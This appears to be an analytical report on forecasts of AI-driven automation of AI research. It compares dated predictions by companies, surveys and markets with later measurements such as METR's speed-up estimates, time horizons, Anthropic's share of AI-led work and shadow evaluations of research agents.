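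The new date relies heavily on a report that outsiders can't fully check. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, and Anthropic then removed the most important evidence from the published version as commercially sensitive, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The models differ most on bottlenecks. METR also measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, and its plausible range includes both a modest acceleration and a huge one.

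Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data from two other companies, OpenAI and Google, on their internal use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than forecast in AI 2027 or by extrapolating METR's chart. Naam argues that tests favour tasks with a clear right answer, while real work is messier. Staff may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would reduce the measured growth. Even so, his comparison directly challenges any model that infers progress on real research from benchmark scores.

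Mowshowitz accepts that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If progress doesn't slow, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### The assumption of no slowdown

Every date from the AI Futures Project's latest models assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The April 2025 forecast also ruled out wars, pandemics and serious disruption to supply chains. For a time, the project's documentation implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of the forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Since August 2026 the project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. A forecast that allows for slowdowns should therefore give a later date, by an amount that depends on how likely a slowdown is and how long it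 would last.

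## Company leaders' dated forecasts and what was later measured

People who build forecasting models have to guess what the leading AI companies can already do and how many people and chips they will assign to automating research. The companies' leaders have used models that the public has not seen, and they decide how to assign those people and chips, so their forecasts are partly statements of intent. They also have reasons to sound confident, since an early date can attract investors and recruits. Two of their dated forecasts have come due, and a third runs to the end of 2028.

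### OpenAI's research intern

Sam Altman said in an October 2025 livestream that it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He gave no probability, and "plausible" could mean a 30% chance or an 80% chance, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the forecast. He also gave no test for whether OpenAI had met either goal.

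OpenAI declared the first goal reached on 6 September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that does well-defined research work under a person's direction and can handle some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman's sentence in the livestream included none of these conditions. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and judged the result, and that nobody outside the company can check the work.

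OpenAI's data leave some doubt about whether its agents met even its own definition. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. This doesn't contradict the announcement, because the definition allows human direction. But the definition also covers tasks that take a few days, and OpenAI found that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex. The data include weaker models from early in the year, so September's agents may have needed less help.

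In October 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated a 43% chance that OpenAI's announcement met a stricter version of the milestone, which requires an "autonomous" system. It had lowered its estimate slightly because of the word "autonomous". The announcement was already a month old, so the 43% reflects doubt about the wording and the evidence rather than about the future. Altman's forecast was right and on time by OpenAI's definition, but slightly more likely wrong than right by the stricter one. OpenAI did not rate any model as equal to a mid-career engineer's assistance until November.

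The March 2028 target could lead to the same argument. OpenAI now describes the automated researcher as one that works "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment, which falls well short of strict RSI. It has not said how long the researcher's projects should be, or how much supervision it could need and still meet the target. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was vaguer. Chan and colleagues quote his 2025 prediction that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away", which no one can judge to be wrong for some time.

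### The share of code that AI writes

At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He thought it might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve months, or by March 2026.

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. If he meant all the world's code, his forecast was far too early. In February 2026, a month before the second deadline, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 4% of changes on the code-sharing site GitHub. Other companies' tools would add to this share, but Chan and colleagues report that even at Google, AI generated only half of new code in 2026.

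The forecast was more accurate at Anthropic. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, according to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026). In a securities filing that October, covered by the news site Infobae, Anthropic put Claude's share of September's code contributions at over 90%. The May share could already have been above 90%, and Anthropic may have counted differently in the two reports. But if Claude's share passed 90% between May and September, reaching that level took 14 to 18 months rather than the forecast three to six, even at a company with strong reason to use its own product.

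These percentages are easy to misread. State of AI was correcting a widely shared post that had misreported 80% of the code as 80% of the engineers. The share of code that AI writes also differs from the share of programming work it does, because a person can spend a day specifying and checking a program that AI wrote in its entirety.

Code per person is somewhat more informative about speed. Kwa notes that Anthropic's code output per contributor was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. He used the last figure to estimate 2.8 times the output per researcher, before corrections.

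This estimate hardly depends on how easily extra code can replace other research work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers will have moved to other work, so an eightfold increase in code means that coding is about 23 times as fast and takes up 17% of their time. Research output per person is then 2.75 times the old level. If code is a very good replacement, researchers spend 95% of their time coding, at 4.2 times the old speed, and output per person is 3.07 times the old level.

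According to Anthropic's October filing, its engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By Kwa's formula, this would mean 6.7 times the output per researcher and, with a fixed number of chips, progress 2.8 times as fast. METR directly estimated the pace at Anthropic in October at only about twice the old rate.

Kwa's model can also give about 2 if code is a poor substitute for other work, but coding would then have to be about 550 times as fast as before AI, which is hard to believe. More likely, much of the new code adds little, or the filing and the earlier report count different things. At METR, Kwa has seen people use AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check, which nobody would have done by hand. A jump from 8 to 45 in a single quarter is also suspicious.

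### Clark's forecast for the end of 2028

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the boldest of the three forecasts in May 2026. In *Automating AI Research*, he put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at "60%+". He describes this as AI that could plausibly build its own successor without help.

The words "could plausibly" matter because a company might have such a system and still keep people involved for safety. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Clark described a system that could be told to make a better version of itself and would then do so entirely on its own. Axios presented the forecast as the chance of a model "fully training its successor". A forecaster who expects companies to keep people in charge should give that event a lower probability than a model merely being able to do it.

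Clark does not expect AI research to be automated in 2026. If the chance is the same in 2027 and 2028, his forecast of 60% by the end of 2028 works out to about 37% a year. He expects the first demonstration to be on smaller models, since the most capable ones are expensive and depend on the work of many people.

Most of his evidence consists of benchmark results:

| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
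|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench) | About 2%, late 2023 | 93.9%, 2026 |
| Reproducing a paper's results from its code (CORE-Bench) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 2.9 times as fast, May 2025 | 52 times as fast, April 2026 |
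| Improving small models by further training (PostTrainBench) | – | 25–28%, against 51% for versions made by people, April 2026 |

A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the training program in the fourth row four times as fast. The task in the last row is the closest to building a successor, and AI was still well behind the researchers who had made the official versions of the same models.

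Clark accepts that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but he doubts that it needs to. In his account, AI mostly advances when researchers scale up a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and scale up again. An uncreative AI could do this too, though it would progress more slowly than one that also had new ideas.

Clark found only faint signs of creativity. In one example, a Gemini model attempted about 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and produced 13 solutions, one of which the mathematicians involved found mildly interesting. Four months later, OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize Problem. This strengthens Clark's case, although he had warned that mathematics might be unusually well suited to AI.

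The main reply is that the benchmarks leave out parts of research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that most tests of automated research give the agent a fixed score to raise, as every test in the table does. A fixed score doesn't measure whether an agent can choose a hypothesis, decide what evidence would settle it or recognise that a project has failed. Clark makes a similar concession about writing fast low-level code for chips, where a program can easily check the result.

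Axios also called Anthropic's publicity about self-improvement a "positioning play", since the company has built its brand on being responsible. That is a reason to examine Clark's evidence closely, but almost all of it is public. The main disagreement is over how much of AI progress depends on open-ended research, and Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know either.

### What agents do at OpenAI

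Most of OpenAI's published figures measure how much AI it uses. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they ran for less total time than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used over $600 of AI a day at the prices outside developers pay, and researchers at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. Mint reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August.

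The figure of 3.1 agent hours per researcher hour measures how heavily researchers use agents, but it is weak evidence of how much faster research goes. An hour of agent time may not equal an hour of a researcher's time, since an agent can spend all night on a dead end or write in ten minutes what would take a person a day. If the hours were equal, OpenAI would have 4.1 times the labour it would have without agents. The number of experiments per researcher, which reached a record in August, is also weak evidence of faster research, because OpenAI's computing power had grown a lot too.

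OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a list of research tasks from Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The list covers deciding what to work on, designing, building and running experiments, and analysing and communicating the results. In January the agents mostly wrote code. By August they did more of every type of work, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output.

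OpenAI counted the amount of text, so the share of planning would probably look small even if agents did a lot of it. A decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while its code may take thousands of lines. OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue is better evidence. On 30 November, the British government's AI Security Institute described the industry in the same way in its *Technical primer*, but added that in some projects AI systems now propose and test their own ideas.

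The success rates come from an AI classifier that reviewed researchers' sessions with agents. The rates rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, so the rates probably overrepresent work that is easy to check.

Frequent interventions show that the agents lack autonomy, but researchers may still save a lot of time, depending on how long each intervention takes. When an agent finishes six hours of work, the gain is large if a researcher stepped in for five minutes and modest if they spent three hours finding out what went wrong. OpenAI reports how often people stepped in but not for how long.

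Some of the less dramatic evidence is more convincing, and it shows that agents have saved time experts used to spend helping colleagues. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help on one of OpenAI's main internal channels, and OpenAI knows of no other staffed channel that has taken over these requests. One team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting.

OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these numbers, partly because experiments need chips. Chips proved scarce in August, when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, that class of model used 59.2% less computing power for the affected type of training, and researchers working on other models used about 85% of the freed computing power. They evidently already had many experiments waiting, so more agents alone would not have let them run many more.

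### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an index meant to measure directly the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. Staff drew on Slack messages and other work records. In July they sampled 20% of activity each week, and a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*.

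The index grades work on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, where Claude "leads". Over 90% was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3, where people direct the AI closely. None of the work was at AL5, which is full autonomy.

In February the share at AL4 had been under 1%. The index counts tasks that pass a threshold, so the increase doesn't mean that Claude did 26 times as much work in August. Suppose that Claude did 70% of a task under close direction in February and 80% of it from a single prompt in August. Claude's contribution has grown by only a seventh, but the whole task now counts as AI-led. Many tasks could pass the threshold at about the same time after one good model release.

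The result also depends on Claude's judgement of its own work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. Much of the work is rated AL3, just below the threshold for AI-led work, so small errors could matter. If the classifier wrongly moved one in ten AL3 tasks up to AL4, the true share would be about 19%.

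If people hand their old tasks to AI and take up new ones, a fixed list of tasks will make automation look more complete than it is. Anthropic checked for this by comparing the work with its list from January, and found no increase in entirely new kinds of tasks done by people. But six or seven months may be too short for such tasks to appear, and thinking or conversation that leaves no written record is hard to count.

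Outsiders may be able to check the 26% figure, since Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. For now, the figure is most useful for comparison with later ones from the same method. It does not establish how much faster the work is going, because converting a share of the work into a speed-up requires assumptions about supervision and bottlenecks.

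Another internal experiment came closer to testing research taste by having Claude choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But a person had already chosen the project and brought it to that point.

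### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues tested what happens when nobody does this for the agent. They took the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of credit for AI use, chips for experiments and full web access. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the result as they would any other submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

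The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, but the engineering went well. The agents debugged their own machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

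The agents' judgement was much worse. The one working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents started with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up when the results were poor, and wrote papers about what didn't work. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both agents also left more than half their AI credit unspent.

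An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, and it warned the agents about many of the problems that human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of running better experiments. It is unclear whether the AI reviewer could recognise good research, because it never saw a good paper and may reject everything.

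Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and had spent months on their own approach to the same question. Bias could have lowered the agents' scores by a point or two, but it probably doesn't explain scores this low. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and saw nearly all the same failures. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the result describes the AI of mid-2026.

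The standard was also high. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. Before the agents were tested, 12 colleagues gave a median 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Much of the work at an AI company is less open-ended than writing a conference paper, and if Clark is right about how the field advances, agents could fail this test and still build better models.

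Shadow evaluations measure what an agent can do alone, not how much time it saves a researcher. The agents' surveys of earlier work impressed both reviewers, who also thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. A supervisor who had checked in after five hours and insisted on a larger dataset might have had something useful within the week. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against full automation in mid-2026, but compatible with a large speed-up for researchers who use the same agents.

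### METR's studies of programmers

METR's experiments measure speed directly. In the first, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects between February and June 2025, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones. METR published the results in February 2026.

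| Period and developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| From August 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

METR considers the newer results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so those who expected to gain most stayed away. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to record the time each task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

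METR concludes that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are very weak evidence about how much faster. This kind of experiment becomes harder to run as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it. The results also concern people maintaining software they know well. AI researchers often write new code for a single experiment, where AI may help more, and they spend much of their time on work other than coding.

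Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but rely on people's guesses. METR asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much AI had changed their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR phrased the question.

When respondents looked back to March 2025, their median estimate of the gain in value was 1.3 times. METR's first experiment, in which AI slowed developers down, was running at that time. Both results could be correct because the two groups differed, but the developers in the experiment had also believed they were faster. METR's staff, who know this finding well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

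Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could see the published work of two of them and was confident both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. The survey makes a modest gain in early 2026 plausible but is poor evidence for claims of four or ten times the output.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

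In an investigation at Anthropic from August to October 2026, METR studied the speed of AI progress. It estimated that Anthropic's models had recently improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to a summary by Globaia. METR's staff also examined data on computing power and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the speedup.

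The result depends on the choice of tests and models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. AI helped mainly by assisting researchers. It could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life".

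Anthropic made stronger claims about AI speeding up its research over the same year. In April it said the effect of AI was "well short" of a lasting doubling in the pace of progress, as Kwa notes. In August it said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By early November it was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

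Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from extra chips. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). On a generous reading, METR's central estimate meets both conditions. On a strict reading, AI alone must double the pace, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that it has multiplied the pace by only 1.7.

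This estimate also provides a rough check on the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report. Those with access to the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The effect on the overall pace of progress depends on how much other parts of the work limit it. When staff were reporting a gain of about four times, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research disagreed and guessed that people working five times as fast would be enough.

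If each doubling of the pace of progress takes the same proportional gain in productivity, a 12-fold gain makes progress 1.6 times as fast under Anthropic's conversion, close to the estimate of 1.7, and 2.9 times as fast under Redwood Research's. If Redwood Research is right about the bottlenecks, a pace of 1.7 means that staff were working about 3.4 times as fast and overrated their productivity by a factor of three or four. If Anthropic is right, staff may have judged their productivity accurately, and AI will have to make them far more productive still before progress speeds up much further.

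## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 checked against results

Many people who forecast when AI research will be automated have also made predictions for the end of 2025 or 2026, which are much easier to check. They predicted quantities that their longer forecasts depend on, such as benchmark scores, time horizons and AI companies' revenue. The largest collection comes from AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI and has run a forecasting survey for each year.

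### The survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey for 2025 was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It drew 421 respondents, who could answer any of 11 questions about where AI would stand at the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Most heard of it through X or AI Digest's newsletter. According to Epoch AI, half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, while the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 for a similar milestone. The results therefore show how well people who expect fast progress can forecast one year ahead, but are weak evidence of how well AI researchers in general can.

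Five questions concerned benchmarks that test skills useful for AI research.

| Benchmark | What the AI has to do | Best score shown to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Improve machine-learning programs | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Solve tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
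| OSWorld | Do simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Solve extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench is the closest of the five to AI research. In each of its seven tasks, the AI gets a working program and has to make it faster or more accurate. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 matches an expert's reference solution. When METR gave skilled engineers eight hours per task, the median score was 0.66 and the 90th percentile was 1.22, so Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 beats the typical expert but not the best ones. That score covers only five of the tasks. The true figure for the end of 2025 may be higher, as Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better.

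The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. Before 2025 began, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. This already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The overall median turned out right because most people answered later. Anyone who knew about o3 had to predict a rise of 17 points instead of 39.

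Respondents were furthest off on Cybench, partly because the survey understated the best score so far. It gave 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Respondents forecast a rise of 27 points, to 62%. The same rise from 45% would have given 72% and halved their error. Some respondents also expected companies to avoid publishing results that made their models look good at hacking.

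Forecasters who expect early automation did well individually. Ajeya Cotra came third, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff finished in the top tenth of 413 ranked forecasters. Kokotajlo was 41st overall and eighth among the 138 people who had answered before o3. He and his colleague Thomas Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress. Cotra overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. But the respondents' median was too low on Cybench and OSWorld and too high only on SWE-bench Verified, so the benchmark errors had no consistent direction.

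### Revenue and risk ratings

The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12) of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Cotra's forecast of $17 billion was also too low.

Here too the starting figure was out of date. The survey put revenue at $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, while Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give $21.8 billion from a start of $6.4 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

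Revenue matters for forecasts of automation because it pays for chips and researchers, and because the AI Futures Project uses it as one way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. Revenue above forecasts is also some evidence that customers found AI more useful than forecasters expected. But a company can sell far more AI without automating much more of its own research.

Respondents overestimated public concern, which could affect the chance of a deliberate slowdown. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

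Four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of dangerous abilities under its old safety framework. The category most relevant to research automation was Model Autonomy, which included self-improvement. The median respondent gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would raise it from Low to Medium, and o3-mini soon reached Medium. Respondents also gave a 60% chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity, which happened, and 30% to one for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. They gave persuasion 40%, but OpenAI dropped that category, so the question had no result.

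The weapons question shows how much a score can depend on who resolves the question. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare it ambiguous because OpenAI had changed how it rated these risks, but it counts as "yes" in the final results. With that resolution, the three resolved questions have Brier scores of 0.12, 0.16 and 0.49. The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Without the weapons question, it would be a respectable 0.14.

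### Forecasts of time horizons for 2026

Forecasters can be compared more directly on METR's time horizon, because several predicted it for the same date. On 14 January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was around 40. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, held by Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours, and Cotra added a few hours because recent progress might have been faster.

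In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. On 5 March Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been much too conservative. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

In April and May, the LEAP panel forecast the 80% horizon for the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.5 hours among superforecasters, 3.4 among experts and 3 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos, which already exceeded the public's forecast.

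The two sets of forecasts use different success rates, but the growth they imply is comparable. If a horizon grows from *h*₀ to *h*₁ in *t* months,

doubling time = *t* / log₂(*h*₁/*h*₀).

The table applies this to the time between each forecast and the end of 2026, counting LEAP's from the start of its survey.

| Forecaster | Success rate | Record at the time | Forecast for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
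|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January | 50% | 4.8 hours | 24 hours | 5.0 months |
| Cotra, March | 50% | 12 hours | Over 100 hours | Under 3.3 months |
| LEAP experts, April–May | 80% | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May | 80% | 1.5 hours | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months |
| LEAP public, April–May | 80% | 1.5 hours | 3 hours | 8.4 months |

The experts and superforecasters expected almost exactly the seven-month doubling time that METR had found for the years since 2019. This could be a coincidence, since many panellists may have guessed without calculating a trend. But anyone who relied on the long-run average would have missed the faster growth of the previous two years.

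On 20 November 2026 METR published new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

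If that means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low, though the result is close to her 80th percentile. Her March guess could still be roughly right. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September, and if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, 40 hours then would become about 85 hours by the end of December.

Another of Cotra's January forecasts fits the new measurement better. She expected the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks, to rise from 154 to 169. Naam describes a rule of thumb that each five-point rise in this index goes with one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the 50% horizon follows the same rule, a 15-point rise would mean three doublings, taking Opus 4.5's 50% horizon to about 39 hours. Cotra's direct forecast for the horizon was about 60% of that, because she based it mainly on the slower long-run trend.

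METR's latest 80% horizons are probably well above LEAP's forecasts too. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work implies 80% horizons, extrapolated from index scores, of roughly nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's. If the OpenAI figure is right, AI has already passed eight hours, which the median LEAP expert expected by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028.

A forecast about a different kind of time horizon proved wrong even sooner. In the Think Fast project, researchers measured the length of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model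 could do nearly all the test tasks.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if its tests include both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, but acknowledged that the new set still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do (METR 2026). According to Planned Obsolescence, Opus 4.6 then solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four reliably.

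The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than three and a half doublings above the lower one, or over a year of progress at four months per doubling. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. The November doubling time of 3.6 months makes it less likely that the acceleration was a statistical accident, although METR had to change the test to get that figure.

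Choices in the analysis matter too, but less. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). At four months per doubling, a 20% drop equals about five or six weeks of progress.

A deeper problem is that a very long task may be many shorter ones. Cotra points out that a team can divide a month-long software project into parts but could not divide an hour of debugging. If AI agents can split up projects in the same way, reliable success on 80-hour tasks might let them make progress on projects of any size, and the horizon could rise sharply without a comparable gain in ability. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project well enough could take two months.

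### Markets on the 2026 survey

AI Digest ran its second survey until 25 January 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion. Manifold users created markets on several of these questions. The table compares the prices of those markets and two related ones with the latest evidence.

| Question for the end of 2026 | Traders' forecast | Date of price | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
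| Doubling time of METR's horizon | Median about 3.9 months | 8 March | 3.6 months |
| Best score on OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Median about 39% | 9 May | 78%, if a related test counts |
| AI beats the best human on RE-Bench | 84% chance | 9 May | 1.13 at the end of 2025, with more than 1.27 required |
| METR's 50% horizon exceeds 20 hours | 96% chance | 16 June | About a working week |

The 63 traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave an 18% chance to a doubling time under three months, 70% to one under 4.5 months, and 5% to one over seven months. The question resolves according to a line fitted to the horizons of all record-setting models from the 12 months before the latest record. One trader calculated a doubling time of 3.7 months from the models up to Opus 4.6. The median forecast was therefore close to no change, which has been about right so far.

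The final answer may not be based on the 3.6 months in the November report. The rules allow a new set of METR tasks only if it is a clear successor, with tasks of comparable difficulty at each length. METR's new set includes more open-ended tasks, so Eli Lifland, who makes the final decision, will have to judge whether it qualifies. A small difference could change the winning answer, since 3.6 months falls in one band and 3.4 in the next.

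OpenAI-Proof Q&A consists of research and engineering problems that held up OpenAI's staff. The 15 traders on Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* thought a score between 30% and 40% most likely and gave only an 11% chance to a score of 70% or more. Under the market's rules, the latest official version counts if OpenAI changes the set of tasks. OpenAI replaced some of its self-improvement tests in July, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 78% on OpenAI's test of finding the causes of real bugs. Traders badly underestimated the result if that test counts as a new version of OpenAI-Proof Q&A, but if it is a separate test, the score is little evidence of whether they were right.

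The title of Manifold's RE-Bench market, *Will AI outperform the best human expert on machine learning R&D?*, is much broader than its criteria. An AI only has to score above 1.27 on the benchmark, the best result METR obtained by taking the top score from eight human attempts. In May the 23 traders still gave a 6% chance to "before 2026", although AI Digest's best score for 2025 was 1.13. They may have thought that someone would later test a 2025 model on all seven tasks. The other prices, 84% before 2027 and 89% before 2028, imply only a 31% chance that an AI will succeed in 2027 if none has by the end of 2026. Traders probably doubted that anyone would keep testing new models on an old benchmark.

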